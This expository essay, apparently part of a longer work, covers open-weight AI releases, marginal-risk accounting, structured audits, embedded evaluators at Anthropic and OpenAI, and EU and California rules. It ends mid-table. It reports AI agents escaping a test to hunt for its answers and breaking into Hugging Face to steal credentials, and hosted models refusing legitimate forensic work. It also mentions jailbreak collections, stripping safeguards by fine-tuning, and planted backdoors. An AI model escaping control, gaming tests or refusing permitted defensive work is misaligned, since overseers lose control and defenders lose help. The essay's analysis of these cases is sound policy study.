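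Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, provided the maker has had time to prepare a patch. The patch removes the problem completely and often installs automatically. Flaws in other systems can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only fully effective remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing.

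Pathogens are even harder to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. In his July post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei worries that capable models may let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while a defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

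The main uncertainty with pathogens is how many attackers could use the information a model gave them. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not give people significantly better access to the relevant information than the internet did. The models tested were much weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. If many attackers had the laboratory skills to use a method, publishing it would clearly favour them.

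The hacking model falls between these cases. It can keep finding new flaws for whoever runs it, whereas a disclosed flaw only has to be fixed once. Whether defenders or attackers benefit more depends on who examines a given program first and how quickly users install the fix. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 built its attacks before the fixes had reached users, which is discouraging for defenders who rely on fast updates.

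Some AI-assisted attacks exploit human habits rather than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People are used to recognising each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit and few would want to give it up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers discarded the generated articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

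Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mostly of systems that imitate people. Defenders may fare better against hacking, because software can be patched. Their comparison leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a release that slightly reduces security might still be worthwhile.

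### Marginal risk

A dangerous answer from an open model matters less if the same answer is on Wikipedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. To assess it, they set out six steps:

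1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse did not complete all of these steps. The dangers they describe may still be real, but those studies had not shown that open models made them worse.

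Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that anyone had succeeded in misusing an open model this way. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image generators let people without any skill make them of a particular person, on a laptop or even a phone, and there were already victims. Since the generators had spread too widely to contain, they recommended acting against models tailored for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

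The judgement about software flaws is now outdated. It depended on defenders continuing to have better access than attackers to the most advanced tools, and it came two years before an open-weight model could write working attacks on a browser. Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models and defences improved, so an old judgement of "low marginal risk" shouldn't be applied to a new model.

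### How small increases accumulate

The small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about can add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using AI cause 100 serious incidents a year, and that five companies each release a model that raises the number by 10 per cent:

100 × 1.1^5 ≈ 161

The yearly number rises from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161. The fifth company compares its model with a baseline that already includes the effects of its competitors' models, and correctly reports an increase of 10 per cent. If each company had promised not to add more than 15 per cent, all five would have kept the promise while the total rose by 61 per cent.

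How bad a given percentage increase is depends on the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the first release adds 10 incidents a year and the fifth adds about 15, although both companies report the same percentage increase.

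Whether anyone notices risk accumulating across releases depends on the baseline used to judge each new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline rises as more dangerous models are released, so each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release only against earlier ones.

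Some companies' policies judge a model's risk against a baseline that shifts as competitors release their own models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined thirteen published safety frameworks and found that at least six considered a competitor's models when assessing risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival.

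Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

This objection has good replies. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their total probability well, but it is often possible to compare risks with an existing situation. For this reason, Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure, and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. A fixed baseline would still allow comparison and would show the full 61 per cent.

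The increases also may not multiply. If a new model is no better than one already available to attackers, it may add almost nothing. But this is true only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely, because attackers can do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either one alone.

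Better defences can offset the increases too. If defenders in the example cut the number of incidents by 8 per cent after each release, the total after five releases is:

100 × (1.1 × 0.92)^5 ≈ 106

Marginal risk therefore accumulates much faster where fixes are slow or don't exist than where defenders can keep up, so the same series of releases could be tolerable for browser security but unacceptable for biology.

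Another reply is that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors publish anyway. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable safety evaluations. Attackers would soon have had other models even if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* questions whether "everyone else is doing it" morally excuses putting everybody's lives at risk.

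A company's estimate of what its own release will change will be wrong unless it accounts for competitors. A government or an industry agreement can set one rule for all five companies, so there is no reason for that rule to ignore the combined effect of their releases.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a public policy issue in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of leading American models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 co-signatories published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging Washington not to restrict open weights. A later version lists about 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and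 Amazon. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its closed models from competition. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models.

Both sides oppose a ban and say that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, although Amodei limits the point about competition to "at least some use cases". Both acknowledge that a developer can't take back released weights. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

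The letter says that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, and argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. It doesn't say that defenders will gain more. Amodei reads it as making stronger claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejects both and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

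The signatories and Amodei disagree more clearly about what to do. The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release. Waiting for harm is more dangerous with open weights than with a hosted service, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Testing has limits too, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed, but it at least produces evidence while the developer can still decide not to release the model.

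The evidence on safeguards partly supports both sides. Open weights help people develop safeguards. Because outside researchers could train tamper-resistant models themselves, they were able to show that many fail after a few hundred training steps. But users can also train the models to remove whatever safeguards the researchers develop. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks, because a programmer who finds a faulty line of code can read and repair it, but nobody can yet read trillions of weights in this way.

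Closed models are not reliably safe either, as the signatories point out. Bengio and colleagues describe a public project that collected over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules. Such attacks have become less successful but still often work. The host of a closed model can respond by fixing the model for all users at once, which the developer of an open model can't do. Amodei therefore has the stronger position on keeping safeguards in force, though the letter's is stronger on finding where they fail.

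### Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion

The best-known evidence for the letter's claim about defence came a week before the letter was published. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal clusters. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

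Investigators then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code. The safety filters on the hosted models they tried first blocked those requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

Hugging Face analyzed the breach by running Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the breach, but Hugging Face's own account mentions using it only for the analysis.

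The company did not yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers. The hosted models that refused much of the investigative work, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, were also closed, and an open model did the work instead.

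Sacks concluded that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. But attackers also benefit from models that refuse fewer requests. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that helped Hugging Face, refused none of the simulated attacks that Irregular gave it.

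Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. That is sound advice for a company with the necessary hardware and staff, but a small business under attack may have neither.

The case shows that an open-weight model can be the best tool available to a defender, for two reasons. The first is that it avoids the refusals caused by Anthropic's filters, though Anthropic could reduce these by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. The second is confidentiality, which is harder for a hosted service to match because a company has good reason not to send its passwords to anyone else during a break-in.

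But one success can't show which side gains more. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, it signed the July letter, and it reported the results itself. Nobody has counted the attacks that open models helped with over the same period, and such attacks are hard to trace. GLM-5.2 also helped only after the break-in. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare many incidents, including how quickly defenders recovered with and without open models.

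### Safety research that needs the weights

Defenders also benefit from research that is impossible through a chat window. Studying how a model reaches its answers requires reading its internal activations, and testing its safeguards against tampering requires retraining it. ProjectDiscovery needed the weights of a Qwen model to plant hidden behaviour in it and demonstrate the danger. Testers with the weights can use the same tools as a real attacker, which Tse and colleagues consider more realistic than probing a hosted model from outside.

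Refusals can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that used a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave in online communities, including abusive behavior. Most hosted models would have suppressed the abuse and spoiled the simulation.

Many questions about safeguards can be studied without the newest models. The main experiments on filtering training data used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Other questions arise only in more capable systems. For example, Anthropic has examined the internals of its own models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested, according to Bengio and colleagues. Outsiders can't repeat that work without the weights.

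The benefit of a release should therefore be measured at the margin too. If researchers can already download Kimi K3, a slightly better open model adds only what they could not have learned from K3. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh such benefits against the added risk, so even a complete assessment of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open-weight models at current levels of ability reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because they help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do. But it adds that they also help other researchers build more powerful systems, which it considers probably harmful on balance.

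### Concentration of power

A company that controls a widely used closed model decides who may use it and which requests it will refuse. OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor affected thousands of programmers who had no part in the dispute, and Anthropic's filters determined what Hugging Face could investigate with Anthropic's models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that more people should help decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model, and open weights let them do so by changing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists spreading power and reducing single points of failure among the safety benefits of open weights, and greater potential for misuse among the drawbacks.

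Freely downloadable weights don't spread power evenly, however. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about 6 million dollars, an expense that anyone who downloads the models avoids. But they doubted that open models would do much to reduce the concentration of chipmaking and cloud computing in a few companies. If two organisations have the same weights and one has a thousand times as many chips, it can run a thousand times as many copies.

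Open models can create single points of failure too. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to make products more varied, while Tse and colleagues worry that many products could inherit the same flaw from one base model. Both can happen at once, because fine-tuning may give two chatbots different styles and skills but leave them open to the same attack.

Amodei's main fear about power is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army and security services. If developers elsewhere published their weights, that government's opponents would have some AI of their own, but not the chips to match a state. Amodei would instead restrict chip sales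 to China, which might keep power from the Chinese government but would also help the United States and its leading companies stay ahead.

The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that public awareness of what AI can do also makes it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. But the group could use open weights too, and no provider would be able to notice what it was planning.

How much safety people gain from spreading power depends on what the model can do. When many providers offer translation or programming tools, competition limits what any one of them can charge or forbid, and a single bad provider does little damage. But if thousands of people had a model that let them make a dangerous pathogen, one malicious user could be enough to cause a disaster, even if all the others meant well.

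## Letting outsiders inspect a system without giving them a copy

Some research that needs a model's weights can be done without the developer publishing them. An outside team can work on the developer's machines, or send in its tests and receive only the results. The developer keeps control of the model, but also decides what the team may see.

### Five requirements for an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model could help someone make a pathogen once its refusals are removed. The developer won't share the weights, and the auditor won't share her test questions because the developer could train the model to pass them. Trask and colleagues, who named the copy problem, call their general answer structured transparency. It means enforcing agreed rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show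 that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components and illustrate them with a letter. Each has a counterpart in the audit.

| Component | In a letter | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the text from the postal service | The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
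| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can work out the weights or the questions from the published result |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote the letter | The auditor can confirm that she is testing the model customers use |
| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test ran as written |
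| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the test or extract more data alone |

Privacy and verification often conflict because the easiest way to check something is to look at it. A fingerprint of the weights, like those publishers use to sign open models, partly solves this problem. The test computer can confirm that the file it loaded matches the fingerprint without showing the auditor the file. The auditor still needs assurance that customers get answers from the same file.

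An audit is harder when the evidence is dangerous to publish. If a model gives dangerous answers, the auditor can't safely release them as proof. She can publish a score instead, but readers then have to trust that it is accurate.

That trust leads to what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who can see everything could also misuse what she sees. An auditor might leak secrets to a rival, or go easy on a developer because she needs it to invite her back. A second auditor could check her work, but would have to learn the same secrets. Trask and colleagues think digital tools can ease both bundling and recursive oversight, because a computer can work out an agreed result without showing anyone the data behind it.

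### Four levels of access

Structured access can range from using a chat window to working in the developer's office. What an auditor can find depends on how deeply the developer lets her inspect the system.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Failures of the service as customers meet it, filters included | Answers from which to train another model |
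| Fine-tuning | What the model can do after someone trains away its refusals | Hazardous answers, and training examples from a less guarded model |
| Internal activations | Signs of knowledge or reasoning that the answers don't show | The model's dimensions, and much richer training material |
| Full weights on the developer's premises | Anything a test can reveal, including the effects of changing the weights | The whole model, if a copy gets out |

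An outside inspector can't rule out that a model could help someone make a pathogen just by querying it, because a model that refuses may still be able to give dangerous instructions. With fine-tuning access, the inspector could retrain the model as an attacker would and test the result, while the altered model stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI used this kind of fine-tuning to test gpt-oss.

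Activations would let her look for knowledge that the model never puts into words, but they involve a lot of data. For a model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, stored at two bytes each, the amount is:

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

A test of a million tokens would produce about 1.3 terabytes of data, not much less than Kimi K3's weights file. A developer has good reason to make an outside inspector analyse this data on the developer's machines and take away only summaries. Much smaller disclosures have given away parts of a model. In 2024, a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars, using only the token scores that the company's API returned.

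A developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves the building. If an auditor could take out 10 megabytes per visit, she would need 156,000 visits to copy a file the size of K3. This limit doesn't protect ideas, since she can remember a useful training method and describe it in a sentence.

Even full access doesn't guarantee that tests will predict how a model behaves in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test settings.

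### Enclaves and proofs

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In the audit, the developer would send the enclave encrypted weights, and the auditor would send it encrypted questions. As with OPAQUE's encrypted weights, each side would release its decryption key only after checking which software the chip was running. The enclave would then run the test and output only the agreed score.

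In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, enclave mode slowed typical language-model work by less than 7 per cent, and large models by almost nothing. But the test used models that fit on very few chips. K3 needs at least twenty H100s, so the traffic between chips would need protection as well. It also matters who keeps the machine, because some attacks on enclaves need physical access to the chip. The developer has that access if the audit takes place in its own data centre.

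Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation splits secret data among several computers. It takes less computation, but the computers must exchange many more messages.

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without learning the weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which identifies them like a fingerprint. It then runs the model normally and supplies a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced it.

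Such proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters used, proving one run that used a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours, and proving a test of 1,000 questions would take more than two years on the same hardware.

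The auditor could save most of this by having the developer commit to all its answers first and then demanding proofs for a random few. If the developer had faked 5 per cent of the answers, 60 random checks would catch it with a probability of:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

At 19 hours each, those 60 proofs would still take about 48 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. Newer systems may be faster. Even a perfect proof would show only that particular weights gave a particular answer, and the auditor would still have to judge whether the answer was dangerous.

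### The promise of embedded evaluators

Many questions about risk concern the developer rather than the weights. An auditor may want to know what the developer's monitors have flagged, how its staff use unreleased models, or whether they ignored a warning. She can learn this only from internal records and conversations.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at his company, with "employee-level" access. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge that includes independent evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

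Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

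Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

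Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the second tier have similar publication rights but less access. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, started in the first tier.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources the assessors may receive, depending on the assessment.

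Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has the longest assignment with published terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs by reading the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

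Apollo can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Assessors in the programme have less access than employees. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in a story reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors also need OpenAI's involvement before having a substantive conversation with staff it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the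 relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the four choices but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

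An earlier investigation shows that short visits can miss evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

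### Who watches the evaluators

An evaluator who works with several companies could also accidentally reveal one developer's plans to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits what can leak, but also leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work.

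Another difficulty is that an evaluator that depends on a company for access could lose that access by criticising the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR, for example, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, which it also uses for research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

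Employees also take risks when they talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who think such conversations could get them fired will tell evaluators less.

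### What METR could say about Anthropic

The best example so far of what high-access inspection can achieve is a separate METR project that began before the embedded programme. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably much of the reason.

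METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Other researchers might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

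The inspection still gave the public information it could not have got from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

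### One fact, several audiences

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

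The same fact can be worth very different things to different readers.

| Fact | The public | A competitor | An attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a hacking test | Shows how urgent better defences are | Shows how far behind it is | Shows which model to try |
| A prompt that gets past a filter | Lets others confirm the flaw | Lets it test its own filter | Works at once |
| The websites in the training data | Lets authors look for their work | Suggests data to collect | Suggests where to plant harmful text |
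| The method behind a training speed-up | Shows how fast risks may grow | Saves months of experiments | Helps little without many chips |

McCandlish's second reason is sound for the last row, but it is hard to separate from the first. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and keeping the method secret protected its lead as well as everyone's safety.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn against accepting such claims at face value. They study systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and argue that companies can use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They want regulators to match disclosure to its audience, starting with information that wouldn't help rivals or people trying to cheat the system. A lender might first have to publish its error rates. If it wrongly rejected 20 per cent of reliable borrowers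 in one group and 5 per cent in another, it would have to explain the difference and perhaps reveal more. A regulator of AI developers could likewise start with counts of safety incidents and demand the logs only if the counts looked bad.

### What the law makes developers disclose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of "trust but verify" approach to the state's governor in June 2025. It found systemic opacity in important areas of the industry and recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators.

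California passed SB 53 that September. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 90 times the main training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report in which they summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

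SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and exempts these reports from public-records requests. The state can then respond to a flaw without revealing it to attackers. As passed, the law does not require an independent audit, so officials have to rely largely on what companies and whistleblowers tell them.

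AB 2013, another California law, has applied to generative AI since January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. The law has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the required disclosures took its property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its claimed trade secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them. The ruling was preliminary, and a company that identified a specific secret might have a stronger case.

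The European Union has its own training-data summary, which follows a template the European Commission published in July 2025. For scraped web pages, a developer has to name the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can use the list to see whether its site was a major source, though a small blog probably won't appear. Developers report dataset sizes only in broad ranges and don't have to disclose the exact mix or the filtering code, so a competitor couldn't rebuild the dataset from the summary. An auditor couldn't use it to check for leaked test questions or planted documents either.

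### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects on users. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release.

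The researchers had made the indicators stricter and added new companies, so the drop doesn't mean every company became more secretive. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below average despite releasing open weights. This fits Islam and Zaman's finding that open-weight developers often publish little about how they trained their models. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

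### What inspection does not give the user

None of these arrangements lets an ordinary user run the model. A hospital can read METR's findings and a developer's safety report before buying a hosted service, but it can't repeat METR's tests on its own machines or check the evidence that was redacted. It may not know whether the developer has changed the model since METR tested it.

The hospital also cannot adapt the model beyond what the developer's fine-tuning service allows, keep a version that works well, or move it to another provider. The evaluators are in a similar position. When Apollo's four months at OpenAI end, its team will keep its reports but need a new agreement to run another test.

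## How governments treat open releases

METR and Apollo Research could inspect closed models only because the developers gave them access. Governments can set rules without a developer's agreement, but they can enforce them only on people and companies within their jurisdiction. Rules for an open-weight model can apply before its release, at release, when another company hosts it, or when someone uses it.

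| Where the rule acts | Example | Who has to obey | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The EU's required tests for the most capable models | The developer | Developers who stay out of the EU market |
| At publication | China's proposed export licences | Chinese developers about to publish weights | Weights already published |
| At hosting | A reported American plan to make hosts liable for Chinese models | Cloud companies | Copies on private machines |
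| On the user | The American order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Federal agencies | Everyone else |

### What the EU requires before release

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training the GPT-2-sized model in the earlier cost example took 2.7 × 10^20 operations, far below the threshold, while the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10^24, which is above it.

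Developers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish the training-data summary. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there.

The EU AI Act is less strict than the Open Source Initiative about what counts as open source. The developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, but not the training code or data. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's revenue clause would therefore probably disqualify it, while GLM-5.2's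 MIT licence would qualify.

A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate less heavily trained models because of what they can do. By the training rule used earlier, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each of 20 trillion tokens would cross the line:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

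Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft means little once anyone can download the weights, but the other duties apply to open and closed models alike. The developer runs the tests itself, and no government examiner has to approve the release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model.

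### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who changes a model may take on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the change uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

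| Modification | Computing used | Line to cross | New provider? |
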